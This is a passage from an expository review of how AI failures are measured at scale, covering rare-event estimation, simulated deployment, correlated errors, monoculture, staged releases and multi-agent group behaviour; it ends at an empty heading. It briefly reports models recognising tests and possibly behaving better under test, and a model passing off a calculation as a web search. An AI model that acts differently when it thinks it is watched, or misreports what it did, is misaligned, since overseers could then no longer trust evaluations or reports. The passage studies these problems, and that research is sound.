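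To remedy this, they trained the model until the forecast became accurate. In the password game, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks rarer. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the error about threefold. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that training against a risk score can make it a worse measure of real risk, because the model may fail in ways the score doesn't measure.

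Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness, the use of one specific sentence to represent all harmful answers. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to recover the original model's probabilities. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but needed only a tenth to a twentieth as many samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers another way to estimate individual probabilities, which could also be used in Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

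With their better estimates, Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the worst case among unseen queries. But the queries were 25 rewordings each of 309 requests, divided at random, so the test included other wordings of nearly every unseen query. In one case, an innocent change of wording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand, so a small test that included only the safer wording could miss the risk.

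Another approach is to break one very small probability into several larger ones. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) does this by finding prompts that produce moderately bad behaviour, then searching among similar prompts for worse behaviour, and repeating the search. If one in ten prompts passes at each of four stages, the final behaviour has a probability of one in 10,000. The paper estimates how often 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce extremely long answers. An artificial procedure generates the prompts, so the results are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

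### Testing on real conversations

OpenAI has used its own traffic to make tests more like deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model and replaced that model's last answer with one from a new model. Another model checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour to predict how common they would be in deployment. After release, the researchers compared the predicted rates with the actual ones. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5.

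OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation's predictions were off by a median factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21. The simulation predicted that the model would pass off a calculation as a web search in 1.7 of every 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated software and the real service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in what users asked added little error between these two successive models. The researchers caution that a model with quite new abilities could change usage far more.

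The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also no better overall than assuming each rate would match the previous model's. They did better on the kinds of misbehaviour that changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to predict.

Even a very large conventional test can miss failures if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. Real conversations also remove this problem. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it classified at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with about 5% of real conversations.

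The number of simulated conversations still limits which failures this method can find. OpenAI says the rarest behaviour it can measure occurs in about one in 200,000 messages. A million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. OpenAI therefore still relies on targeted tests and deliberate attacks to look for very rare and serious failures.

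### Copies that fail together

The arithmetic so far treats failures as independent. But copies of one model have the same parameters, so if one copy gets a question wrong, the others probably will too. Statisticians measure this tendency with the correlation ρ, which is 0 if errors are independent and 1 if the copies always fail together.

Correlation between failures makes the number of failures vary much more from day to day, though the expected number stays the same. Suppose that each of 1,000 copies has a 5% chance of failing on a given day, so about 50 fail on an average day. If failures are independent, the number typically differs from 50 by about 7. With a correlation of 0.1, the typical difference is about 69, so many days have few failures and some have well over a hundred.

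To see how much information a correlated group provides, consider the average of n errors. If each error has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the average has variance

(σ²/n)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

The average of k independent errors has variance σ²/k. The two are equal when

k = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ),

and this k is the group's effective number, meaning how many independent members would carry as much information. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula is exact for raw errors only if all members' errors have the same variance.

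| Copies | Effective number if ρ = 0.01 | if ρ = 0.1 | if ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.5 |

With a correlation of 0.1 between their errors, 1,000 copies count as about 10 independent ones, and a million count as hardly more, because the effective number cannot exceed 1 divided by the correlation. As with the effects between species in May's model, errors partly cancel as the group grows if they are independent, but add up if they are shared.

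### How strongly do models' errors agree?

Repeated answers from one model are highly correlated. In an experiment reported in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), models rated each item ten times. The correlation between repeated ratings ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

Using different models helps less than one might hope because they often make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right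 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, while nine models with the same accuracy but independent errors would have reached about 94% by majority vote.

Some of this agreement may reflect disputed questions, since an answer counted as an error if it disagreed with most of 100 human readers, who were often divided. But Kohli found that question difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 among ten open models that judged which of two answers was better, which made them equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Using models from different families, or different prompts, didn't remove the shared errors.

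In a larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the wrong answers chosen by 349 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Random choice among the wrong answers would have given 13% and 33%, though that is a low baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others to anyone. More worryingly, the more accurate models agreed more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

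Models also tend to share errors on specialised questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best model alone. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model was right. A second model used to check the first is therefore likely to miss many of the same errors.

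### Many services, one model

Shared errors matter more when many organisations rely on the same model, a situation researchers call algorithmic monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) analysed firms that can rank job applicants with either their own method or a common algorithm. The common algorithm may be the better choice for each firm, yet the firms can make worse decisions collectively if they all adopt it. This can happen under normal conditions, without a sudden breakdown of the algorithm.

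The people the firms judge may suffer too. If every firm uses the same model to assess applicants, an applicant has in effect one chance instead of the several that independent assessments would give. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) tested whether systems built from shared components fail the same people, and found that sharing training data appeared to make this more common. By then, hundreds of applications already used the same model, GPT-3.

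Kim and colleagues used real résumés to simulate up to 20 firms hiring for the same job, with each firm interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms had used one model with the same ranking, 75% would have got none. Part of the difference between random choice and the language models is harmless, because firms that judge accurately should reject the same unsuitable applicants. The simulation shows that the models' decisions overlap heavily, but not how many of the shared rejections were mistakes.

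Monoculture can also help applicants. Kim and colleagues cite Peng and Garg's argument that firms fill about the same number of jobs with or without a shared model, while applicants whom the model favours get more offers and can choose the job they prefer. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises the same result as also showing that outcomes become more variable for applicants at high risk. The average applicant may therefore gain from a shared model, while those whom it misjudges cannot find a firm that would assess them differently.

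### What can a staged release reveal?

In a staged release, a developer offers a new system to a small share of users first and expands access if nothing goes wrong. The table covers a hypothetical service that will handle ten million queries a day and spends a week at each stage. Its figures assume that failures are independent and that someone notices them.

| Share of users | Queries in a week | Chance of seeing a 1-in-100,000 failure | Chance of seeing a 1-in-10-million failure |
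|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700,000 | 99.9% | 7% |
| 10% | 7 million | over 99.9% | 50% |
| 100% | 70 million | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

The first stage finds moderately rare failures far more reliably than a test of 1,000 queries. It also limits the damage while the developer responds, because a failure that occurs once in 100,000 queries happens about 100 times a day in the full service but only once a day in the first stage. The rarest failures will probably still appear only after most users have access.

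Early stages can also improve forecasts. Jones and colleagues suggest using queries from a small trial as the test set, then tracking the highest elicitation probability as use grows. A developer could then see how close the model is to a serious failure before one happens, and update the forecast when users' behavior changes.

Live use also tests parts of the system that simulations leave out. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests customer-service agents in simulated conversations before evaluating them with real customers. The simulation caught failed calls to the agents' tools, but it used imitations of any tools that could change an account. So delays, stored data and the side effects of real actions remained untested until customers used the system.

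A staged release gives much weaker evidence about failures with a shared cause. If every copy fails on the same unusual event, such as a change to a website they all use, a week without that event provides little evidence about the failure, however many copies are running, so a longer trial would help more than a larger one. Early users may also differ from later ones, and attackers may wait until a system is widely available before they put much effort into attacking it. If a failure depends on how many users or agents affect one another, it may appear only above a critical number that no early stage reaches.

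## Do larger populations of AI agents reach different collective outcomes?

Researchers have found critical sizes of this kind in simple games between AI agents. Larger groups were certain to settle on a particular word in one experiment but stopped reaching agreement in another. These results are compatible because the agents in the two experiments had different information about their group. Later work suggests that researchers can sometimes predict such outcomes from a single agent's responses, if they measure those responses under the conditions the agent will meet in the group.

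### The naming game

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) varied the size of a group of AI agents from two to around ten thousand. Most experiments compare one agent with a group of a single fixed size. The agents played the naming game, a standard way to study how conventions form, which other researchers had already run with human volunteers. Some of the same researchers had earlier found that groups of language models playing this game can settle on a shared word without being told to. Those groups sometimes favoured one word even though single agents did not.

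The game consists of many short meetings:

1. The simulation picks two agents at random from the group.
2. Each agent chooses one of two words without seeing the other's choice.
3. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points. If they differ, both lose 50.
4. Both agents remember the two words and the result, but only for their last five meetings.

The agent's goal in the prompt is to score as many points as possible. The prompt doesn't mention a group, so an agent has no information about how many others there are. A run counts as reaching consensus once at least 98% of recent meetings have produced a match.

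Flint and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Phi-4 and Qwen QwQ-32B on eleven pairs of socially sensitive words, such as "man" and "woman". Each group contained copies of only one model.

Running thousands of copies of the model would have been expensive, so the researchers simulated the largest populations using a table of its responses. With two words and up to five remembered meetings, an agent can have 1,365 different memories, including an empty one. The researchers measured the model's probability of choosing each word for every memory, and the simulated agents chose at random with those probabilities. In the preprint, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) compared this method with groups of real model copies in three cases, and the results matched closely.

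### How a group's bias can differ from its members' bias

An agent's individual bias is its preference when its memory is empty. A group's bias is the share of runs that end in consensus on each word. In groups of 24, Flint and colleagues found that interaction could do three things to an individual bias:

- It could amplify the bias. Single Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American", and groups of them chose it more often still.
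- It could create a bias. Llama and GPT-4o agents were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African".
- It could reverse the bias. Single Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay".

The last two are cases of collective bias, a preference in a group's outcomes that its members don't show alone. The direction of the bias also depends on the model. Single agents of all four models had nearly identical preferences between "her" and "his", but groups of Qwen and Phi agents settled on "her", while groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents settled on "his".

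In the simplest version of the naming game, each agent has a fixed bias, and a group can only amplify it. Groups of language models can also show a bias that is absent from their members' first choices, because each model's later choices depend on what it remembers. For example, an agent with an empty memory might choose two words equally often, but switch to one of them slightly more readily after a mismatch. Testing single agents with empty memories would miss this asymmetry, but it would show up in a group, where agents go through many mismatches.

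Flint and colleagues call all three patterns "collective misalignment", but they use the term more narrowly than most writers on AI safety do. They mean that a group's outcome departs from its members' initial preferences, not that it conflicts with human values.

### From three agents to a thousand

The effect of size is clearest in GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African". The second column of the table gives the published results. The third shows how far from even the split would typically be if the agents' first choices were tosses of a fair coin.

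| Agents | Consensus on "African" | Typical departure from an even split |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 29 percentage points |
| 10 | 72.0% | 16 points |
| 100 | 98.1% | 5 points |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1.6 points |

With three agents, a word can take an early lead by luck. Each agent remembers only a few meetings, so one or two matches on "White" soon fill most of the group's memory. The agents then keep choosing "White" because it has worked, and the run ends within a few rounds, before the model's slight tendency towards "African" can have much effect.

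In a group of 1,000, lucky choices in one part of the group mostly cancel those in another, so neither word gets a large early lead. The slight tendency towards "African" acts in the same direction in meeting after meeting, so it gradually moves the whole group, and chance is too weak to reverse it. At intermediate sizes, some runs end quickly by luck, while others stay mixed for a long time before the favoured word wins.

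A rough calculation shows why the critical size can vary so much. In a group of N agents, the typical random departure is 50/√N percentage points. If the model's asymmetry moves the group by d points over the same period, the two effects are equal when N = (50/d)², so an asymmetry ten times weaker needs a group a hundred times as large to dominate. An asymmetry of 10 points would dominate in groups of more than 25 agents, while one of half a point would need more than 10,000.

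The measured thresholds vary over a similar range. Llama groups of only two agents always chose the same word from "short" and "tall", while chance still had some effect on Qwen groups of around 10,000 agents choosing between "Black" and "White". City St George's, the London university where Flint works, stresses that there is no single number at which groups change, because the threshold depends on the model and the decision.

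In *Cognitive Cells*, Ferreira (2026) describes another group's statistical model with the same two regimes. Chance determines what the agents agree on in one regime, while in the other their interactions amplify weak biases until those biases determine the outcome.

Cases with a weak asymmetry are the hardest to test. Someone who ran the GPT-4o group of ten agents 20 times would see about 14 runs end on "African" and 6 on "White". A developer might take this as a mild bias and expect a large population to give varied results too, but a group of 1,000 would end on the same word every time. Above the critical size, adding more agents doesn't change which word wins.

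### What happens in a very large population

Flint and colleagues also calculated what would happen in an infinitely large population, using mean-field theory. The calculation sorts agents by what they remember. If x_k is the share of agents with memory k, then

dx_k/dt = −x_k + Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

The first term is the loss of agents whose memory changes when they meet another agent. The second adds up all the meetings that produce memory k. The probability that an agent with memory i meets one with memory j is x_i x_j, and P_k(i, j) is the probability that the first agent then has memory k. The measured table of responses supplies every P_k(i, j), so the theory needs no further experiments with the model.

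In most cases, the equation leads to full consensus on one word. For many combinations of model and words, only consensus on the favoured word is stable, so a large population that agreed on the other word would abandon it after a small disturbance. In other cases, consensus on either word is stable, and the starting point determines which one the population adopts.

GPT-4o's choice between "White" and "African" is a case of the second kind, according to the preprint's stability figures. A population of 1,000 agents with empty memories always ends on "African", but a population that had already agreed on "White" would tend to keep it. A real deployment could therefore behave differently if its agents had a history, or if a small group formed a convention before others joined.

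Larger populations don't always reach consensus either. Large populations of Llama agents often failed to agree on "old" or "young", or on "less" or "more", although small ones succeeded. According to the theory, neither "less" nor "more" is stable as a consensus, so a large population keeps drifting back to a mixture of the two. In a small group, chance can still push every agent to the same word.

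The researchers also tested a version in which agents briefly explained their choices. Groups still developed a bias that grew stronger with group size, but cost limited how many sizes the researchers could test, and they have not established whether reversals also occur. Any two agents in the main experiment could meet, and no group mixed different models. Groups with a fixed network of contacts, or with several models, might have quite different thresholds.

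### Agents that can see everyone

De Marzo and colleagues found that large groups often could not agree at all. Their agents also chose between two options, but each agent saw a list of every other agent's name and current opinion. At each step, the simulation picked one agent, showed it this list, and asked which option it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and earned nothing for agreeing. Every run began with opinions evenly split.

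In groups of 50 agents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. In another experiment, a group of 150 Llama 3 70B agents could split whenever it failed to agree. It split repeatedly until the remaining groups were small enough to agree. One group of 25 agents agreed quickly.

For most models, the pull of the majority (β in the Curie-Weiss model) eventually weakens as groups grow, while the β needed for unanimity rises. In a unanimous group, an agent that reconsiders will choose the other side with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of N agents then has about Ne^(−2β) dissenters at any time. For the group to reach and keep full agreement, this number must be below about one, which requires

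β > ½ ln N.

Agreement becomes impossible in practice at the size where the falling β meets this rising requirement. The time needed to agree grows in proportion to the logarithm of N below that size and exponentially above it. The table lists the critical sizes for three models, with the required β and the lasting majority that the Curie-Weiss equation predicts at that β.

| Model | Critical size | Required β | Predicted majority |
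|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | about 30 | 1.7 | 96% |
| GPT-4o | about 80 | 2.2 | 99% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | about 1,000 | 3.5 | 99.9% |

The last column shows that a group just above its critical size stays close to consensus but always has one or two dissenters. This is a failure if every agent must follow the decision, but a 96% majority is ample for a vote. The group becomes truly disordered only if β falls below the threshold of 1, which De Marzo and colleagues observed for some models in still larger groups.

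The reason the pull weakens is unclear. The models counted items in long lists almost as well as in short ones, so the length of the list alone probably doesn't explain it. More capable models, as measured by the 57-subject exam MMLU, had higher critical sizes. De Marzo and colleagues compared this with the finding that primates with larger neocortices tend to live in larger groups, and with Dunbar's estimate that a person can maintain about 200 relationships. However, the trend for language models is based on at most eight models, and the result for 1,000 GPT-4 Turbo agents comes from a single run.

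### Why one experiment found more order and the other less

In the naming game, 1,000 GPT-4o agents always agreed on "African", but in the experiment with full lists of opinions, groups of much more than 80 GPT-4o agents could not reliably agree. The critical size therefore depends on the experiment's setup as well as the model.

| Feature | Flint and colleagues | De Marzo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
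| What an agent sees | its own last five meetings | every other agent's opinion |
| Effect of group size on the prompt | none | the list gets longer |
| Reward for matching | yes | no |
| Preference for one option | part of what they studied | removed as far as possible |
| Main result in larger groups | the same word wins every time | unanimity becomes unattainable |

The effect of population size depends mostly on what each agent sees. In the naming game, an agent's prompt looks the same in a group of ten as in a group of ten thousand, so its responses don't change with group size and growth mainly reduces the influence of chance. When each agent sees the whole group, growth also makes the list in its prompt longer, and the model becomes less likely to follow the majority.

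Another difference is that Flint and colleagues mainly studied which word a group agrees on, while De Marzo and colleagues studied whether a group agrees at all. De Marzo and colleagues deliberately removed the kind of bias that determines the outcome of the naming game. Language models strongly prefer "yes" to "no", for instance, so the researchers used arbitrary letters and swapped them at random between steps. Without a favoured option, only its own majority can push a large group consistently in one direction.

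Chance therefore has opposite effects in the two experiments. In a small naming game, it can lead the group to settle on the less favoured word, so outcomes are more regular in larger groups, where chance matters less. In the other experiment, chance helps a group get past its last few dissenters, so a large group with little random variation gets stuck just short of unanimity. Llama's failure to agree on "less" or "more" in large naming games resembles the second case, since small groups reached agreement by luck.

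Agreement among agents can be harmful. The AlphaGalileo news release *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, which covers work by De Marzo's team, describes a follow-up study in which groups of individually well-behaved agents agreed on wrong decisions. A designer who wants agents to check one another might therefore prefer a group that doesn't agree too easily.

### Older models and newer ones

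Both experiments used models that their developers have since replaced. The newest model version that De Marzo and colleagues listed in 2025 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, although ScienceAlert's *1000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* describes the study's agents as some of today's most capable. AlphaGalileo's account of the study as published in August 2026 still lists ten models and limits from about 30 to 1,000.

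The old results give only limited guidance about current models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no sign of reaching its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the experiment, so more capable models may have higher limits. The naming game results give no reason to think that newer models would lack biases that depend on memory. But the four models differed so much from one another, even on the same words, that testers would have to measure a new model's threshold rather than infer it from theirs.

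An experiment on a different collective outcome, the variety of what agents write, used more recent models. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) let groups of three agents talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic, a task or assigned roles. They tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, three times each.

To measure variety, the researchers converted the text from every ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They calculated how far the embedding had moved from its starting point, on a scale where 0 means the same direction. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of their text soon stopped changing. Text from the last 500 rounds was on average only 0.19 from the first ten rounds. In a separate comparison matched for topic and length, discussions between people on Reddit moved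 0.14 further than the agents' discussions.

Kong and colleagues call this semantic collapse and tried thirteen kinds of remedy, including changing the prompts, mixing models from different companies, adding outside material every 30 rounds and training a model to be more varied. None reliably restored coherent variety. Making word choice extremely random made one model's vocabulary about 36 times as large but reduced the variety of meaning.

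One of the remedies was to change the number of agents to 1, 5 or 10, but no size produced a reliable improvement. A single model that kept reading its own earlier output also moved away from its starting point and then levelled off, much like a group. The collapse therefore does not require interaction, and the levelling-off is not an emergent property of the group. Kong and colleagues suspect that the cause is how language models generate text, since each new passage depends on earlier ones and reinforces their dominant themes.

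The evidence about size is limited. Each condition had only three runs per model, mostly of 200 rounds, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Ten agents are also far fewer than the hundreds or thousands at which some naming games changed. Adding a few agents didn't eliminate repetition, but the experiment can't rule out an effect in much larger groups.

### Does "different" mean "unpredictable"?

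In the naming game, larger groups were more predictable. The outcome was close to a coin toss for three GPT-4o agents and certain for 1,000. A group can therefore behave differently from its members and still be easy to predict from the right measurements. An agent's first choice was a poor guide to the group, but its responses to all 1,365 memories were enough to calculate the result for a large population.

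*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (Baumann and Starnini, 2026) tested this approach on a harder problem, in which agents have different numbers of contacts. It simulated how a post spreads among 1,000 agents on a social network.

A few randomly chosen agents, the seeds, share the post at the start. Each time one of an agent's contacts shares it, the agent receives a prompt stating that m of the k accounts it follows support the post, and answers yes or no to sharing it. An agent that refuses may reconsider when more contacts share, but an agent can't undo a share. The cascade ends when no new agent shares the post.

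All the agents used Mistral 7B, a small open model, and the prompt described them as users who want to maximise engagement. The experiment used four short political posts, two about migration, one about defunding the police and one about gun ownership. It also used three kinds of artificial network. Two were random networks, one with an average of two contacts per agent and the other with an average of five. The third had an average of about six, but contained hubs with up to 155.

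### Measuring one agent's response

Baumann and Starnini first measured f(m, k), the probability that an agent shares a post when m of its k contacts have shared it. They queried the model 200 times for each combination of m and k, or about two million times per post.

Even when the same percentage of contacts had shared a post, an agent's likelihood of sharing it depended on how many contacts it had. When 2 of 10 contacts had shared a post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had shared it, the agent did so between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. The table shows how many contacts had to share a post before an agent was more likely than not to do the same. Its last column is calculated from the other two.

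| Contacts | Share of contacts needed | Number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 28–34% | 6–7 |
| 50 | 18–29% | 9–15 |
| 152 | 8–12% | 12–18 |

An agent with more contacts needs a larger number of them, but a smaller percentage, to adopt a behaviour before it does the same. Standard models of how behaviour spreads usually assume that either the number or the percentage is fixed.

Baumann and Starnini see this as consistent with De Marzo's finding that a majority's influence depends on group size. In both studies, agents responded to the number of others as well as to percentages. But De Marzo's agents followed a majority less reliably in larger groups, while Baumann and Starnini's became more willing to join a minority. This may simply be because choosing between two equal options differs from choosing whether to share a post.

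The content of the post mattered most for agents with few contacts. When one of an agent's three contacts had shared the post about guns, the agent shared it 82% of the time, compared with at most 23% for the other posts.

### From one response to a cascade

An agent may get several chances to share, so its probability of having shared by the time m contacts have done so is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] × [1 − f(2, k)] × … × [1 − f(m, k)].

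Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of sharing after one of its contacts shares, 20% after a second does and 50% after a third does. The chance that it doesn't share any of the three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 36%, so the chance that it shares is 64%.

The researchers put these probabilities into a mean-field theory for networks. Let q be the chance that an agent at the end of a randomly chosen link has shared the post. This agent is either a seed or has been persuaded by its other contacts, each of whom has also shared with probability q. If ρ is the share of seeds, then

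q = ρ + (1 − ρ)A(q),

where A(q) is the average chance that such an agent is persuaded. The calculation starts from q = 0 and stops at the first solution. If only a few seeds are present, the first solution may be a small cascade. With slightly more seeds, that solution can disappear, and the cascade grows until it reaches a much larger one. This is the tipping point.

The predictions closely matched the full simulations with language models, including most tipping points. On the network with hubs, the share of seeds needed for a post to reach at least half the agents ranged from 6% to 15%, depending on the post. On the random network with five contacts per agent, it ranged from 6% to 21%. The post about guns behaved differently on the sparsest network, where it reached about 73% of agents with a seed share of only 1.6%. The largest mismatch was for the post about the police, which spread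 slightly earlier than predicted.

This success is not very surprising. The agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so f(m, k) described their decisions completely. Predictions that left out the number of contacts failed, and that result is more informative.

| Response used in the prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Measured separately for each number of contacts | close match |
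| Averaged over all numbers of contacts | wrong by 17 to 38 percentage points on average on the network with hubs |
| From an agent with 155 contacts, applied by percentage | every network tips with the smallest share of seeds |
| From an agent with 155 contacts, applied by number | the post hardly spreads |

The simple average failed on the network with hubs because it gave each number of contacts equal weight, regardless of how many agents had that number. Agents with ten or more contacts were 11% of the population but made up 94% of the average. These agents need a smaller percentage of their contacts to share a post before they share it too, so the average made the network seem too easy to persuade. Weighting the average by the number of agents of each kind reduced the error but did not eliminate it. For the post about guns on the sparsest network, the simple average made the population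 seem too hard to persuade and failed to predict a cascade that reached most of it.

No standard correction would fix these errors, because they depend on the post as well as the network. The average is exact if every agent has the same number of contacts, and it becomes less accurate as those numbers become more unequal. A response measured in a group where everyone sees everyone, as in De Marzo's experiment, can therefore give a very poor prediction for a social network.

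### How far such predictions could reach

Baumann and Starnini kept the population at 1,000, so their experiment doesn't directly test the effect of size. Their equation doesn't include the number of agents, which implies that a network of a million agents would have the same percentage of sharers if the distribution of contacts and the share of seeds stayed the same. Growth would change this percentage if it gave agents more contacts or created larger hubs. It would also make outcomes near a tipping point more consistent, since chance makes the transition less sharp in a small population.

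The experiment used one small model, one prompt and four posts, and the researchers did not test whether rewording a post would change the result. Real social networks also contain many groups of mutual friends, which make this version of the theory less accurate.

The harder problem is the number of circumstances in which an agent's response must be measured. In the naming game, an agent that remembered five meetings could have 1,365 different memories, and remembering ten would raise that to about 1.4 million. On a social network, the number of queries needed to measure an agent's responses grows with the square of the largest number of contacts any agent has. Agents in commercial use also read long messages, play assigned roles and recognise who sent them something, so nobody could measure every case. Ferreira proposes starting with simpler units. Researchers would publish a datasheet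 of measurements for one small, unchanging model, then vary only the number of copies and how they communicate.

Baumann and Starnini suggest gradually adding detail to the measurements, such as a separate response for each role, until the predictions match simulated groups. The measurements must be most precise near a tipping point, where a small error can change the prediction from a post reaching a few agents to it reaching most of them. They would also have to be repeated if the software around the agents changed. For example, if a platform displayed the percentage of contacts who had shared a post instead of the number, the agents might respond differently, and the old measurements would no longer predict the cascade.

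## Do more agents do a task better?

Naming games have no right answer, so they can't show whether a larger group does better work. On a real task, several agents can search in different places at once and check one another's results. But if the total amount of computation is fixed, each agent gets only a share of it. Agents also know about each other's work only through messages, which leave out much of what the sender has read. And when one agent passes on a mistake, the others may build on it.

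### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team. (They are a different group from the Kim, Garg and colleagues who studied correlated errors.) The 2026 revision of their paper covers 260 configurations, each a combination of a model, an arrangement of agents and one of six benchmarks. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and five arrangements:

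- A single agent works through the whole task in one sequence of steps.
- Independent agents each work alone, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- Decentralised agents debate with one another for three rounds and then settle on an answer.
- Centralised agents work under an orchestrator, another agent that divides up the task and checks the results.
- Hybrid teams have an orchestrator but also let the agents message each other directly.

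Nearly all the teams had three working agents, so the study mainly compares one agent with three, not small teams with large ones. The table shows a single agent's average success rate and the best and worst team results the paper gives for each benchmark. The changes are relative, so +80.8% means the success rate rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
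| Financial research | 34.9% | centralised, +80.8% | independent, +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | decentralised, +9.2% | independent, −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | decentralised, +5.6% | independent, −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | independent, +1.7% | centralised, −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | hybrid, −2.1% | independent, −14.9% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | hybrid, −39.1% | independent, −70.0% |

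The average change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but the results followed a clear pattern that the average doesn't show. Financial questions split easily into parts. One agent can read the news about a merger while another reads the official filings and a third studies the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these one at a time and often doesn't search widely enough.

Crafting an item in Minecraft takes a few steps, each of which depends on the one before. A single agent can make a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent did necessary work, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

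Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same prompts and tools, and report an average budget of 4,800 tokens per attempt for each. Other figures in the paper make it doubtful that the budgets were equal. A single agent is allowed at most 10 steps, but three debating agents can take 27 in total and three supervised agents 45. The paper also reports five times as many successes per token for single agents as for hybrid teams, although their success rates were almost the same, which is impossible if both used the same number of tokens. If the teams did use more computation, that may explain some of their gain on financial questions, and it makes their losses in Minecraft more striking.

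### Does checking stop errors from spreading?

Kim and colleagues used the agents' written reasoning to estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused, on a scale where a single agent scores 1. Independent agents, whose work nobody checked, scored 17.2. Teams with a central checker scored 4.4, hybrid teams 5.1 and debating teams 7.8.

Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks and single agents on 53%, so the teams failed about 1.2 times as often. These factors therefore don't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

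A central checker reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone forgot or ignored an established fact in about 16% to 25% of cases, compared with 8% for teams with a central checker. But messages between agents caused mistakes that a single agent can't make, such as misreading another agent or duplicating its work. These affected 1.8% of cases in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid teams, which had the most complicated communication rules.

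### The cost of coordination

Single agents took 7.2 turns on average, independent teams 11.4, decentralised teams 26.1, centralised teams 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted a power law to the number of turns T for a team of n agents:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724.

In a large team, doubling the number of agents would multiply the turns by about 3.3. The formula predicts 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. With a total budget of 4,800 tokens, ten agents would have about 31 tokens per turn, compared with 667 for a single agent. The researchers conclude that under a fixed budget, each agent has too few tokens left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members.

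The exponent is too uncertain to report to three decimal places. It was estimated from arrangements of one to four agents, and teams of three took from 11.4 to 26.1 turns depending on how they communicated. Like an exponent estimated by comparing cities, it mixes the effect of size with the effects of other differences between the systems.

A smaller experiment varied the number of agents directly, from one to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and got worse with more. With the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro, debating teams did best with fewer agents. A peak at seven doesn't fit a firm limit of three or four agents.

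### What can the fitted equation predict?

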